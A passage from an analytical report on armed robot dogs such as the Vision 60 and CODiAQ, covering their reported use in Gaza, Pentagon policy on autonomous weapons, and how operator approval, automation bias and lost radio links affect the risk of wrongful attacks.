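As these writers describe it, the footage is evidence that the Vision 60 could fire a rifle, but not that it fired one at anybody. None of this rules out that an Israeli unit took an armed Vision 60 into Gaza.

### Robots in Gaza

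The evidence that Vision 60s were in Gaza at all is much better, and it mostly concerns robots without guns. In December 2023, Globes' *Israel recruits robot dogs for Gaza fighting* reported that Brothers in Arms, an organisation of Israeli reservists, had bought the army three to collect intelligence. In March 2024, Haaretz's *Gaza becomes Israel’s testing ground for military robots* (Cohen, 2024) put the first batch at four, paid for by donors, and added that the defence establishment had since bought more. The two reports probably describe largely the same donated robots.

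Cohen wrote that soldiers mainly sent the robots in ahead of people and army dogs, to look for bombs and fighters. Several robots had been damaged or destroyed, which suggests they were used in dangerous places and not just in trials behind the lines. He did not mention a gun. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots, which had every reason to raise the alarm about an armed robot, wrote in *Use of robots for military purposes in Gaza* that the machines "do not appear to be weaponised".

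The Vision 60 often carried another robot on its back, Robotican's Rooster, a small drone inside a wheeled cage. The Rooster can roll along a floor, then take off to fly over a staircase or through a window. Robotican's chief executive, Hagai Balshai, told Cohen that the aim was to get in before the soldiers and find traps. In that role the two robots are scouts that may help soldiers decide whom to shoot but do not fire themselves.

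By October 2025, Poulson reports, Robotican was advertising the Rooster with 300 grams of explosive, and Balshai was talking of "surgical strikes inside structures". Ghost Robotics had begun to present itself as the drone's exclusive American seller. A Vision 60 that carried an explosive Rooster to a doorway would be part of a weapon system even without a gun, and a photograph of the closed cage might not show whether the drone had explosive in it. Poulson documents the advertising but no attack launched from a Vision 60.

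Some opponents of the company went well beyond this evidence. In October 2024, an anonymous post claiming responsibility for vandalism in Philadelphia stated that "AI-enabled machine-gun-armed robot dogs" had been used against Palestinians in Gaza. Both accounts of the Israeli footage describe assault rifles, not machine guns. "AI-enabled" may have come from coverage of the US Army's robot at Fort Drum, which, as far as the pictures show, never pointed its rifle at a person.

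## The 2026 safety release and special operations evaluation of CODiAQ

CODiAQ, the latest armed Vision 60 that US special operations units plan to try, carries a 40 mm grenade launcher or a 12-gauge shotgun instead of a rifle. Its name stands for Controller Operated Direct Action Quadruped, and "direct action" is the military's term for raids and other short attacks. Skyborne Technologies, a Brisbane robotics company, makes the weapons and the targeting software.

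More is documented about CODiAQ than about SPUR or SENTRY, including a contract and its price, a named government manager and a US Army safety test. Most of this information comes from Skyborne's own announcements, and US Special Operations Command (USSOCOM) has independently confirmed only a small part of it.

### Two weapons first built for a drone

The grenade launcher, HAVOC, has five rotating tubes, and the shotgun, CHAOS, has a ten-round cylinder. Skyborne Technologies' *Skyborne presents its modular CHAmber Operated Shotgun (CHAOS) payload for UxV platforms* gives the full name of CHAOS as "CHAmber Operated Shotgun", and a USSOCOM spokesperson also matched the names to the weapons this way when speaking to White. NextGen Defense reported the names the other way round.

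Skyborne designed both weapons for its Cerberus drone. According to its *CHAOS 12GA weapon payload delivered for UK Defence and Security Accelerator Contracts*, the company built the CHAOS shotgun for the British defence ministry between May and July 2021 and at that stage had fired it only on the ground. Drone weapons have to be light, which also suits a robot with a small payload. CHAOS weighs 2.48 kg with a laser rangefinder but no ammunition.

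The shotgun's cylinder can hold a mix of lethal, less-lethal and door-breaching rounds, and the operator picks which one to fire. At the advertised 70 rounds a minute, the gun can fire all ten in about eight seconds. Reloading takes 90 seconds and presumably requires a soldier at the robot, so the operator would have to walk the robot back to someone first.

Soldier Systems Daily's *AUSA 25* (2025) describes how CODiAQ's parts fit together. A roll cage on the Vision 60 protects the equipment if the robot falls over. The weapon sits on the Targeting Electronics and Optics Box, which contains the sights and a computer. One person operates both the robot and the weapon with a handheld controller over a single radio link. This keeps the equipment simple, but if the link fails, the operator loses control of both. Skyborne has not explained whether the robot would then stand still with grenades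 loaded or walk back by itself.

The complete robot with a loaded HAVOC weighs 66 kg, according to Skyborne Technologies' *CODiAQ*. Soldier Systems Daily's wording could suggest that the mounted part alone weighs that much, which would be more than the robot itself. A bare Vision 60 weighs 51 kg, so the additions come to about 15 kg, 50% more than the 10 kg payload that Ghost Robotics advertises. The payload figure may be a recommendation for ordinary use rather than a hard limit, but the extra weight probably shortens the runtime. Skyborne gives a runtime of 2.25 hours, compared with 3.15 hours of continuous walking for the unarmed robot.

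### What a grenade launcher asks of the robot

A grenade flies slowly and in a high arc, so the aiming problem differs from SPUR's. Ignoring air resistance, a grenade fired over level ground lands at

distance = v² × sin(2θ) / g,

where v is its speed at the muzzle, θ is the upward angle of the barrel and g is 9.8 metres per second squared. A standard low-velocity 40 mm grenade leaves the barrel at about 76 metres per second. To reach 150 m, the barrel has to point about 7.4 degrees above the horizontal. At 8.4 degrees, the grenade lands about 20 m too far away.

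An error of a tenth of a degree, which would ruin a rifle shot at 1,200 m, shifts the grenade's point of impact by only two metres. That may not matter to the person firing, because an explosive grenade can kill or injure people within about five metres. But the operator still needs an accurate distance, which explains the optional rangefinder. The operator also has to know who else is near the target. The grenade takes about two seconds to cover 150 m, long enough for a child running at four metres per second to cover eight metres and end up beside the man the operator aimed at.

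None of the published descriptions mentions a motorised mount that turns or raises the launcher, so the robot may have to aim partly by turning on the spot and tilting its back.

### USSOCOM's interest before the launch

USSOCOM's interest in these weapons became public at the SOF Week trade fair in Tampa on 7 May, probably in 2024. SOF Week's *2026 Exhibitor Resources* (2026) lists that year's exhibition as running from 19 to 21 May, so the year cannot have been 2026. The fair fell in early May in both 2024 and 2025, but 2024 is more likely because MARSOC, which reportedly led this work too, was in the news on 7 May 2024 for its SENTRY trial.

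The office that buys equipment for USSOCOM's ground troops said at the fair that it was exploring "robotic dog-mounted systems". It had placed them in a portfolio of precision weapons for small ground units, alongside loitering munitions, which are drones that circle until they find a target, then dive into it and explode. A spokesperson confirmed to White that the office was considering Havoc and Chaos, but at first could not confirm which companies were involved. White's updated article identified Skyborne and the CODiAQ contract. The spokesperson said on 22 May that the contract also supported the Marine Corps and the Army.

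USSOCOM was considering the weapons, but another Pentagon office was paying for their development. An official from the buying office said it was "monitoring" the work of the Irregular Warfare Technical Support Directorate, which develops equipment for special operations and counter-terrorism.

The same official said the office was watching user feedback from a project called Innate-Stabilisation for Precision Engagement by Robots. The name suggests a robot that steadies a weapon with its own legs and body, which would save the weight of a separate stabilised mount. Since there was user feedback, people had presumably tried some version of the system. There appears to be no public account of who built it, which robot or weapon it used, or how steady it was, and nobody has publicly said whether CODiAQ uses the results.

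### The October 2025 showing

Skyborne Technologies (2025) launched CODiAQ on 13 October 2025 and exhibited it that week at the Army trade show in Washington where SPUR had appeared four years earlier. Ghost Robotics worked on the project as well as selling the robots. Its staff sent Soldier Systems Daily to see what the magazine called "a project they were working on with Skyborne".

The companies' sales pitch had changed since 2021, when Ghost Robotics assured reporters that SPUR used no autonomy or AI. Skyborne put AI targeting near the top of its announcement and promised that the system could rapidly engage several targets and that operators could learn to use it in a few days.

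Some of Skyborne's claims overstated CODiAQ's progress. In its launch announcement, the company said the system was already "being rolled out to U.S. Government partners for deployment", and its product page calls it "field ready, fully mission capable". Yet seven months after the launch announcement, Skyborne announced that CODiAQ was only then moving from development into evaluation.

### Fourteen robots for $6.5 million

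The magazine HeliOps published the fullest version of Skyborne's May 2026 announcement. Skyborne won the $6.5 million fixed-price contract in a competition. The contract covers 14 robots, 28 weapon modules, training for operators and maintainers, and 24 months of support. That would be enough for one HAVOC and one CHAOS module per robot, though Skyborne doesn't say how many of each are included.

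That is about $464,000 per robot, including training and support. At the reported price of around $160,000 for a Vision 60, the robots alone would cost roughly $2.2 million. The other $4.3 million would have to cover the weapons, targeting boxes, controllers, spare parts and two years of upkeep.

The money comes from a research and development budget under the Pentagon's assistant secretary for special operations. The government could order 14 armed robots without a formal requirement for them because it can use research money to find out whether it wants them. The contract also falls below the Pentagon's threshold for routine announcements, so the lack of an announcement is not a reason to doubt the contract.

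Skyborne promised to deliver the robots for evaluation in 2026 through a "total package fielding event". In Army usage, total package fielding means handing over equipment together with its spares, tools, manuals and training. Skyborne said that several units within USSOCOM and one foreign ally had asked to take part, but it did not name them.

Militarnyi's *U.S. Special Operations Forces to Test CODiAQ Assault Robot Dog* cautioned that the system was still at an early stage and might not meet all military requirements. The size of the order supports this caution, since fourteen robots are enough for several units to learn whether the idea is useful but too few to equip USSOCOM's tens of thousands of personnel.

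### What a Limited Safety Release permits

CODiAQ received what Skyborne Technologies calls a Limited Safety Release after the Army's test and evaluation organisation examined it at Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland. The release lets the system proceed to operational testing and "Combat Evaluations" with USSOCOM and the foreign ally, according to the company's *CODiAQ with Modular Weapon Payload*.

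An Army safety release allows soldiers to handle equipment in a particular trial before anyone has decided to adopt it. The document lists the known hazards and the precautions against them, such as how far people must stand from the muzzle. Issuing a weapon across a force requires separate approval. "Limited" presumably means further restrictions, perhaps on who may use CODiAQ or with which ammunition, but neither Skyborne nor the Army has published them.

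An evaluation could still involve shooting at people, because special operations units sometimes try new equipment on real missions, and a "combat evaluation" may mean that. dev.ua's *Pentagon tests CODiAQ assault dog robots with artificial intelligence* interpreted the permission as covering testing "directly in combat conditions". Skyborne's wording allows this reading, but the company mentioned no country or operation.

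The Aberdeen test is the best independent evidence about any armed Vision 60, but the only public account of the result comes from Skyborne, the seller. Skyborne says the testers validated "key system safety requirements", but does not list those requirements or give the number of shots, falls or failures. Testers would ordinarily want to know whether a weapon like this can fire without a command, whether a knock or stray radio signal can set it off, and whether a soldier can unload it safely after a misfire.

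A robot could pass every such test and still pick out the wrong people. If its software scanned a street with 10 fighters and 190 civilians, correctly flagging 95% of the fighters and wrongly flagging 5% of the civilians, it would flag an average of 9.5 fighters and 9.5 civilians. Half of the people flagged would be civilians. Dropping the launcher on concrete would not reveal this problem. Testers would have to run the software on many scenes with people whose status they already knew, including farmers with tools and fighters without visible weapons, and count both kinds of error.

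To test operators, the testers would put trained people at the controls, give them realistic pictures and little time, and record which shots they approved. They would also need to include cases in which the software was wrong. With CHAOS, an operator who judges the scene correctly can still make a fatal mistake by accidentally selecting a lethal round instead of a less lethal one, even if the shotgun works perfectly.

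Skyborne does not claim that the Army tested target recognition or operators' judgement at Aberdeen. The upcoming evaluations could cover both, but the company has not published a plan for them.

The United States also requires a review of new weapons for consistency with the law of armed conflict, according to *Compliance by Design I*, a Lieber Institute article on American autonomous combat systems. The article recommends that developers build in safeguards for human supervision and document how they test them. Whether CODiAQ has had such a legal review is not public, and a safety release would not replace one.

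### EXITUS AI and the words "controller operated"

Skyborne's targeting software, EXITUS AI, runs on the company's drones as well as on CODiAQ. The company advertises it as a way to "accelerate the 'Kill Chain'", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. According to Skyborne Technologies' *EXITUS AI*, the software helps to recognise and track targets, works out how to aim any type of round, and can share target information between machines to reduce the operator's workload.

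"Controller operated" means that somebody holds a controller, but the term does not specify whether that person presses a button for every shot or sets the weapon to work and watches. Skyborne's public descriptions cover some of the six tasks of an engagement in more detail than others.

| Task | What Skyborne has published | Who probably does it |
|---|---|---|
| Move | The robot "operates autonomously"; one operator has a handheld controller | Person and software |
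| Detect | AI-assisted target recognition | Software, with a person watching the video |
| Track | Tracking by the onboard computer | Software |
| Aim | Software calculates the aim for each type of round | Software, perhaps with a person's corrections |
| Decide | Software is programmable to comply with rules of engagement | Person, but Skyborne does not say so |
| Fire | Nothing specific | Person, or software after approval |

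Skyborne's phrase "Programmable to be compliant with Rules of Engagement" fits two different designs. Rules of engagement are the orders that tell troops when they may use force, and some parts are easy to program. Software could add a safeguard to human control by refusing to fire towards a hospital marked on the map, even when the operator presses the button. But it could also be programmed to treat the rules as permission to fire whenever a target is in a certain area and fits a certain description. A person would then be "on the loop", supervising the weapon, rather than "in the loop", approving each shot.

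The word "autonomously" in the launch announcement probably refers to walking. The sentence begins with "The quadruped" and says that this lets the operator concentrate on the mission, which makes sense for a robot that finds its own footing. NextGen Defense read it that way, but Electronics360's *Company debuts war-ready robot dog with autonomous strike capabilities* (2025) applied the word to the attack in its headline. Skyborne had encouraged the confusion by calling CODiAQ a leap in "autonomous ground systems" in a statement that Dougherty quoted in *Skyborne Technologies unveils grenade launcher firing CODiAQ robotic system*.

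dev.ua reported that the design keeps a human in the loop and rules out firing without an operator's command. It gave no source for this, and the Skyborne announcement that it was summarising contains no such assurance. Onyx was clearer about SENTRY in 2024, when its salesman said that a person decides whether to engage.

Dev.ua's account has some indirect support. Skyborne Technologies describes its weapons as "remotely piloted" in an ethics statement and argues that distance from the fighting helps people make more ethical decisions. That argument holds only if a person is making the decisions. However, the statement is mainly about the company's drones and does not mention CODiAQ. The government's programme manager, Michael Trexler, said in the May 2026 announcement that the evaluations would emphasise "operator control", but did not define the term.

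A person probably approves or fires each shot. The system has a single operator with a live link, and if Skyborne had built a grenade launcher that chooses its own targets, it would have had a reason to advertise that to a Pentagon office interested in AI weapons. But this is an inference from the equipment and the sales material. Neither Skyborne nor the US government has publicly said that CODiAQ cannot fire unless a person approves that particular shot, or explained what in the hardware or software would prevent it.

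### The October 2026 live-fire training

Trexler said his office was working with Skyborne to deliver the robots and give "new equipment live fire training to our Tactical Operators in October 2026". As of early December, there appears to be no public report that the robots arrived or that the training took place or was delayed, though special operations units rarely publicise their training.

New equipment training teaches troops to operate and maintain equipment they have just received. If the October course went ahead, operators will have learned to load the launcher, steer the robot and hit targets on a range. The evaluations that were due to follow are meant to determine whether CODiAQ helps them on a raid. Skyborne has given no end date for those evaluations.

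## Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons and what an operator's approval adds

Companies and commands that handle armed Vision 60s tend to answer questions about control by referring to US policy. SWORD wrote that SPUR adhered to it, MARSOC promised to follow it, and Ghost Robotics cites it when arguing that governments should set the rules. The most important policy is Directive 3000.09. A weapon that picks its own targets can comply with it, because the directive does not require a person to approve every shot.

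### Who selects the target

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons in November 2012, according to a Congressional Research Service primer (2026). A later version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023. It classifies weapons by whether the operator or the weapon selects the target, which means identifying a particular person, object or group for attack.

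An autonomous weapon system can, once switched on, select and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". This includes operator-supervised weapons, which choose and attack targets by themselves while an operator watches and can stop them before they do unacceptable damage. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. Its software may still find, identify and track targets, point them out to the operator and choose when to fire.

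Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the 2023 version of the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons dropped the word "human" before "operator". This changes little, because the Pentagon defines an operator as a person.

In the example of the robot guarding a gate at night, a gun that waits for the guard to approve each shot is semi-autonomous. If someone sets it in the afternoon to shoot any armed person who crosses a line after dark, it is autonomous, even if the guard can press a stop button. The afternoon instruction describes a general class of targets, which is not a "specific target group" under the directive.

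The directive's middle category is slightly looser than the usual idea of a human in the loop, because one selection can cover several targets. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, imagines a commander who sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive, and it is unclear whether the original approval allows the drones to hunt for them one by one.

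With people on foot, the problem could arise within seconds. If an operator selects four men beside a truck and they run into a house, the next person to come out may be someone who lives there. Software might distinguish that person from the four men if it tracked each man separately, but not if it stored only the description "people near the truck".

These definitions do not depend on artificial intelligence. A gun that fires whenever something breaks a beam of light would be autonomous without any AI, while a rifle with excellent image recognition would be semi-autonomous if a person selected every target. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), an article on the law of armed conflict, similarly notes that the prevailing definition of autonomous weapons covers ordinary systems that are decades old. The Army caption that called the Fort Drum rifle "artificial intelligence-enabled"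 therefore does not establish which of the directive's categories the weapon belongs to. Articles that call the Vision 60 semi-autonomous do not establish this either, since they usually mean the way it walks.

### Neither a ban nor a rule about the loop

The directive's central standard is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not contain the phrase "in the loop". A person could exercise judgment by approving a shot, or by deciding where, for how long and against what to use an autonomous weapon.

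Nobody has officially defined "appropriate". Tan cites a 2016 statement in which the US mission to the United Nations described the wording as deliberately vague, because the right amount of judgment depends on the circumstances. That is a sensible reason for flexibility, since there is less time for judgment when a gun is defending a ship from missiles than when it is covering a footpath. But it leaves outsiders without a measurable standard to check, such as a minimum time for viewing an image, a required image quality or a maximum error rate.

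The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons determines which weapons need an extra review, according to Lawfare. It calls the belief that the directive bans some weapons a widespread misperception inside and outside the Pentagon. In War on the Rocks, a former official from the office that rewrote the policy recalls that many people inside the Pentagon thought autonomous weapons were prohibited, while campaigners outside seemed to imagine a basement full of killer robots.

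In Tan's reading, the US military does not currently authorise any offensive, fully autonomous weapon. No reports contradict this, but the Pentagon has not directly confirmed it. Even if he is right, officials could later approve such a weapon without breaking the policy.

The directive also applies only to the US military. It does not control what Ghost Robotics builds for sale, what a police department attaches to a robot, or how the unnamed ally in the CODiAQ evaluation uses its weapons.

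### The senior review and its exceptions

Most new autonomous weapons need approval twice. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree. Before fielding, the approval of the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment is needed instead of that of the under secretary for research and engineering. The reviewers check, among other things, that the weapon keeps its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, and that its designers have considered the risk to people who are not targets.

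Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this senior review, though they still need realistic testing, trained operators and a legal review. The military may also use an operator-supervised autonomous weapon without the senior review to defend a staffed base against sudden or massed attacks, provided the weapon selects only equipment ("materiel") as targets. A similar exception covers the defence of remotely piloted and autonomous vehicles.

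If the Army's gun turret on a Vision 60 at Fort Drum had shot at incoming drones by itself while a soldier supervised, it might have qualified for the base-defense exception to senior approval. The Army would have needed that approval before developing or fielding the same turret to select and shoot people by itself. The Army has not disclosed the turret's purpose at that exercise, so an outsider cannot tell which rule would have applied.

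Zachary Kallenborn, an analyst of drone warfare, told Breaking Defense in 2023 that the exception for defending uncrewed vehicles had made a lethal robot dog easier to develop. He is right about anti-drone guns, but the exception would not let the robot shoot a person who was about to pick it up.

The directive defines fielding as making a weapon available for operational use, "rather than testing, exercises, or experiments". Under the policy, MARSOC's statement that it was not fielding SENTRY therefore meant that it was not making the system available for operational use. A trial would not have required the second approval even if SENTRY had been autonomous, although the first could have applied earlier.

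The "Combat Evaluations" that Skyborne mentions for CODiAQ are harder to classify, because taking a weapon on a real raid to see whether it helps is both an experiment and operational use. A cautious lawyer would probably treat such a raid as fielding, since the people the weapon is aimed at face the same danger whatever the military calls the mission.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Human Rights Watch asked the Pentagon to limit such waivers and to make its reviews transparent. Outsiders have so far learned little about the reviews. In September 2023, a spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon (*After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023).

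### An update that was due in September 2026

The 2023 text was probably still in force in early December 2026, although an update was due by 3 September. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, President Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year.

On 13 August, the Department of War's *DoW Issuances*, the official list of directives, still dated Directive 3000.09 to 25 January 2023 and showed no changes. (The Pentagon now uses Department of War as a second name.) Apparently no new version has been publicly announced since then, but this is weak evidence that the directive is unchanged, because the Pentagon could have revised it without attracting news coverage. The president also ordered a classified annex on sensitive national security issues, so part of the new policy may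 never become public.

The memorandum emphasises faster AI adoption, the chain of command and accountability. It defines controllability as being able to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". A supervised autonomous gun with a stop button could meet that definition. The president did not ask the Pentagon to require human approval of each attack.

In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill that would put some of the policy into law, Liang (2026) reported in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The bill would require ways to intervene in or end an attack, fail-safes that allow manual control, and records of the data and logic behind target selection. An investigator allowed to read those records could use them to determine what a tap on the Army operator's tablet did. The committee still largely endorsed lethal autonomous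 weapons, and when Liang wrote, it was uncertain whether the bill would pass. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the bill did not detail what human judgment would look like.

### The four armed robots compared

Information about how SPUR, SENTRY and CODiAQ divide work between operator and machine comes from their makers. For the Army's Lone Wolf turret, it comes from captions, photographs and video. "Probably" marks an inference from how the equipment works.

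| Task | SPUR | SENTRY | Army turret | CODiAQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move | Person, according to Ghost Robotics | Not public | Not public | Person with a controller; robot places its own feet |
| Detect | Person | Software | Not public | Software assists |
| Track | Person | Software | Not public | Software |
| Aim | Person, with an adjusting crosshair | Probably software | Not public | Software calculates the aim |
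| Decide | Person | Person, according to Onyx | Not public | Not public; probably a person |
| Fire | Person | Not public whether directly or through software | Not public; probably a person with a tablet | Not public; probably a person, directly or by approval |
| Likely class | Remotely operated | Semi-autonomous | Unknown | Semi-autonomous |
| Confidence | Fairly high | Moderate | None | Moderate to low |

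SPUR is the easiest to classify because, according to its makers, a person did everything that the directive would count as selecting and engaging a target. A literal reading could make SPUR semi-autonomous, since any manually fired gun engages only what its operator selects, but this makes no practical difference because neither manually operated nor semi-autonomous weapons need the senior review. The classification is uncertain mainly because nobody outside the two companies has publicly confirmed how the controls worked.

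SENTRY fits the semi-autonomous category well if, as Eric Shell said, a person decides whether to engage. This holds even if the software then waits for a steady aim before firing, because the directive allows software to time the shot. If SENTRY also had a mode in which it selected and fired on targets by itself, the Pentagon would count it as autonomous when deciding whether it needs a senior review.

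Pentagon policy defines an autonomous weapon as one that *can* select and engage targets alone, and a semi-autonomous weapon as one *intended* to engage only targets an operator selects. A robot might therefore seem to meet both definitions if its software could easily connect its tracker to its trigger. Whether it needs senior review depends on its intended modes of operation, so an engineer who inspected the code could still need the military's instructions to know which category applied.

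The Army turret could belong to any category. Its operator at Fort Drum had a tablet, which suggests that it was not fully autonomous there, but a person could also use a tablet to start an autonomous weapon. The stationary targets in Saudi Arabia do not show which category applies, since a person or a program could have selected them.

The best argument that a person selects CODiAQ's targets is the level of review it would otherwise need. If it chose human targets by itself, three of the Pentagon's most senior officials would probably have had to approve its development, which is a lot of effort for an order of 14 robots meant to test whether the idea is useful. However, Skyborne does not state that a person approves each shot. The Pentagon is supposed to record its reasons for exempting any such weapon from senior review. If that record exists for CODiAQ, publishing one sentence of it would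 settle whether the robot counts as an autonomous weapon under Pentagon policy.

### A hundred people and five lawful targets

If SENTRY is semi-autonomous and a Marine approves every shot, the protection that approval gives depends on how often the Marine approves a shot at the wrong person.

As Shell described it, the software sorts what it detects into people, vehicles and drones, so the operator has to tell a fighter from a civilian. But an operator who gets an alert at two in the morning may feel it as a warning of danger.

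The following numbers are invented. Over several weeks, the software flags 100 people near a camp. Five are lawful targets, and the other 95 are farmers, children, drivers and others whom the Marines may not shoot. With enough time to look, the operator wrongly approves 2% of the 95:

95 × 0.02 = 1.9, or about two wrongful approvals.

Under time pressure, the rate rises to 10%:

95 × 0.10 = 9.5, or nine or ten wrongful approvals.

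If the operator also approves all five lawful targets, more than a quarter of the people he approves in the first case, and about two thirds in the second, are people the Marines may not shoot. An operator who correctly identifies 90% of civilians can still be wrong in most of the attacks he approves, because far more civilians than fighters walk past the camera.

A gun that fired at everyone it flagged would attack all 95. Operator approval prevents about 93 of those attacks in the first case and 85 or 86 in the second. Approval is therefore still valuable even though operators make mistakes, but the presence of an operator doesn't prove that the weapon is safe.

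The proportion of fighters matters as much as the operator's skill. If 50 of the 100 people were lawful targets, a 2% error rate would produce only one wrongful approval out of 51 approvals. A unit could get good results while attacking a defended position, then do far worse with the same operator and software on a road used by villagers.

To keep wrongful approvals below a tenth of all approvals in the original example, let *e* be the share of civilians whom the operator wrongly approves:

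95*e* / (5 + 95*e*) < 0.1, which gives *e* < 0.0058.

That is about one mistake per 170 civilians. To be 95% confident that an operator was at least that good, testers would need to show him roughly 510 civilians, and he would have to make no wrongful approvals. They would also have to include fighters, because otherwise an operator could pass by refusing every shot.

A second approver would help if the two people made different mistakes. If each wrongly approves 10% of civilians and their errors are independent, both approve only 1%, or about one person in this example. But both may be looking at the same blurred picture, in which case a second camera angle might help more than a second person. If the second approver repeats half of the first one's mistakes, nearly five wrongful approvals remain.

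### Experiments on following a machine's advice

The calculation treats the operator's error rate as fixed, but the software's suggestion may change it through automation bias. This is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions, either by following a wrong one or by missing something the machine did not point out.

The experiments closest to the robot operator's task are in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook and colleagues, 2024). Participants played the operator of an armed drone. They saw a rapid series of pictures marked as enemies or civilians, then saw one of the pictures again without its mark and had to identify it as enemy or civilian and decide whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random, and they could change their answer. When the robot disagreed, participants usually reversed their decision, and their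 accuracy fell substantially.

Some arithmetic shows how damaging this can be. Suppose a person's first answer is right 70% of the time, and he gives in to six out of ten random objections. Among the cases where the robot objects, he ends up right in

0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.46,

or 46%, which is slightly worse than tossing a coin.

The experiment is limited because its participants were not trained operators and saw the pictures so briefly that they had reason to doubt their memory. SENTRY, as Shell described it, also does not contradict the operator about whether someone is an enemy. The result is more worrying for a later version that labels people as threats than for one that only draws a box around them.

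Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) examined something close to this difference in *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*. People chose which units should attack which targets, using software that either organised the information or recommended a decision. Bad recommendations harmed their choices more than bad information did. The study was a simulation with a small group, but the finding makes sense because someone who has to reach the conclusion himself has more chances to notice that it doesn't fit the information.

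The other type of error is failing to notice what the machine missed. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight task, some with a reliable but imperfect computer that alerted them to important events. For the events it failed to announce, students with the computer responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without one.

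If SENTRY's software missed five people and those rates applied to guards watching its video, a guard who watched as carefully as the unaided students would notice nearly all five. A guard who relied on alerts as much as the aided students did would notice about three. The real figures could be better or worse, because the students were monitoring flight instruments rather than looking for people in the dark.

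Other studies have found less automation bias, or none. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on an aircraft identification task, with advice attributed to either a person or an AI system. Participants with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Overreliance appeared among people with a little more knowledge, then levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short course that makes operators comfortable with a system without teaching them how it fails could therefore encourage overreliance. This is a reason to be wary of Skyborne's promise of training in a few days.

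In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, the last group being civil servants. They compared how closely people followed the same prediction when it came from an algorithm or a human expert, and found no extra deference to the algorithm. This is good evidence against the idea that people always trust machines more than experts. But the experiments concerned office decisions, not the use of weapons, and people who trust both sources equally may still follow bad advice from either.

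The experiments make it likely that a confident, usually correct aid will sometimes lead operators into mistakes they would not have made alone. They do not show how often this would happen with an armed Vision 60. The 2% and 10% in the example are invented, and Onyx, Skyborne and the US military have published no real figures.

A basic test would cost little by military standards. Testers could compare a five-second limit with unlimited time, and pictures with and without software boxes. Each condition would need about 135 pictures of civilians to give an 80% chance of telling a 2% error rate from a 10% one at the usual 95% confidence level, assuming that mistakes on different pictures are independent. Mistakes by one tired operator are not really independent, so a proper test would use more pictures and many operators.

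The directive already provides a reason to do this. It lists human error and "faulty human-machine interaction" among the causes of weapon failure and requires controls that trained operators can readily understand, but it does not set a pass mark.

### Delay and the life of an approval

An approval applies to what the operator saw, which is always slightly out of date. Suppose the video takes 0.2 seconds to arrive, the operator takes two seconds to decide, and the command takes another 0.2 seconds to return. By then the scene is 2.4 seconds old. If the software waits three more seconds for a clear shot, it fires with an approval based on a scene more than five seconds old.

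A designer can limit this by making each approval expire. The gun might fire only within one second of the button press, or only while the operator holds the button down. Holding the button lets the operator cancel by letting go, though the cancellation still has to travel over the radio. Neither Onyx nor Skyborne has said how long an approval lasts on its weapon.

### Jamming and a lost link

If the communications link fails, an operator can no longer withdraw an approval. The version of the Department of Defense directive in force when SPUR appeared required a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle to be designed so that, if communications failed, it would not select and attack targets that an authorised person had not already selected.

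The 2023 version has no equivalent sentence. It treats jamming and degraded communications as possible causes of failure, and requires a weapon that can't complete an attack as intended to stop or request more input from the operator. A weapon designed to start choosing targets when it lost contact would have an autonomous mode, so it would normally need the senior review if those targets were people. Some protection therefore remains, but it now depends partly on how officials classify the weapon, whereas the earlier version set a direct design rule.

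Even the old rule would have allowed a gun to finish attacking a target that the operator had selected before the link failed. That is reasonable for a missile already in the air, which may have no safe way to stop, but a robot with a rifle can simply not fire.

The makers have published very little about what their weapons do in this situation:

| System | What its makers have said about a lost link |
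|---|---|
| SPUR | The gun cannot work without direct operator involvement, so it should stop firing; whether it unloads is not public |
| SENTRY | It works over many kinds of network; its behaviour after losing contact is not public |
| Army turret | Not public |
| CODiAQ | One radio link controls robot and weapon; what either does without it is not public |

One common safeguard is a "heartbeat", a short signal that the control station sends repeatedly. If the robot misses several in a row, it locks the gun. If the station sends five a second and the gun locks after five consecutive losses, the gun stays live for about a second after contact is lost. Interference that destroys 10% of the signals at random would lock the gun by mistake about once every six hours, and a jammer that destroys 30% would lock it about once every two minutes.

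Soldiers would find the second case maddening, and some would ask for a longer delay before the gun locked. Waiting for ten missed signals would make false locks rare again but leave the gun live for two seconds without contact. No setting removes this conflict, but testers can at least measure it by jamming the link at different strengths and recording how long the gun stays ready to fire.

The robot's movement needs its own rule. Standing still keeps it predictable, but an enemy may be able to collect the loaded weapon. Walking back along its route could bring it home, but it could also meet soldiers who don't know whether the gun is safe. It is sensible to lock the gun before the robot moves, and an empty chamber would be safer still. A cable avoids jamming, but it can snag on rubble and limits how far the robot can go.

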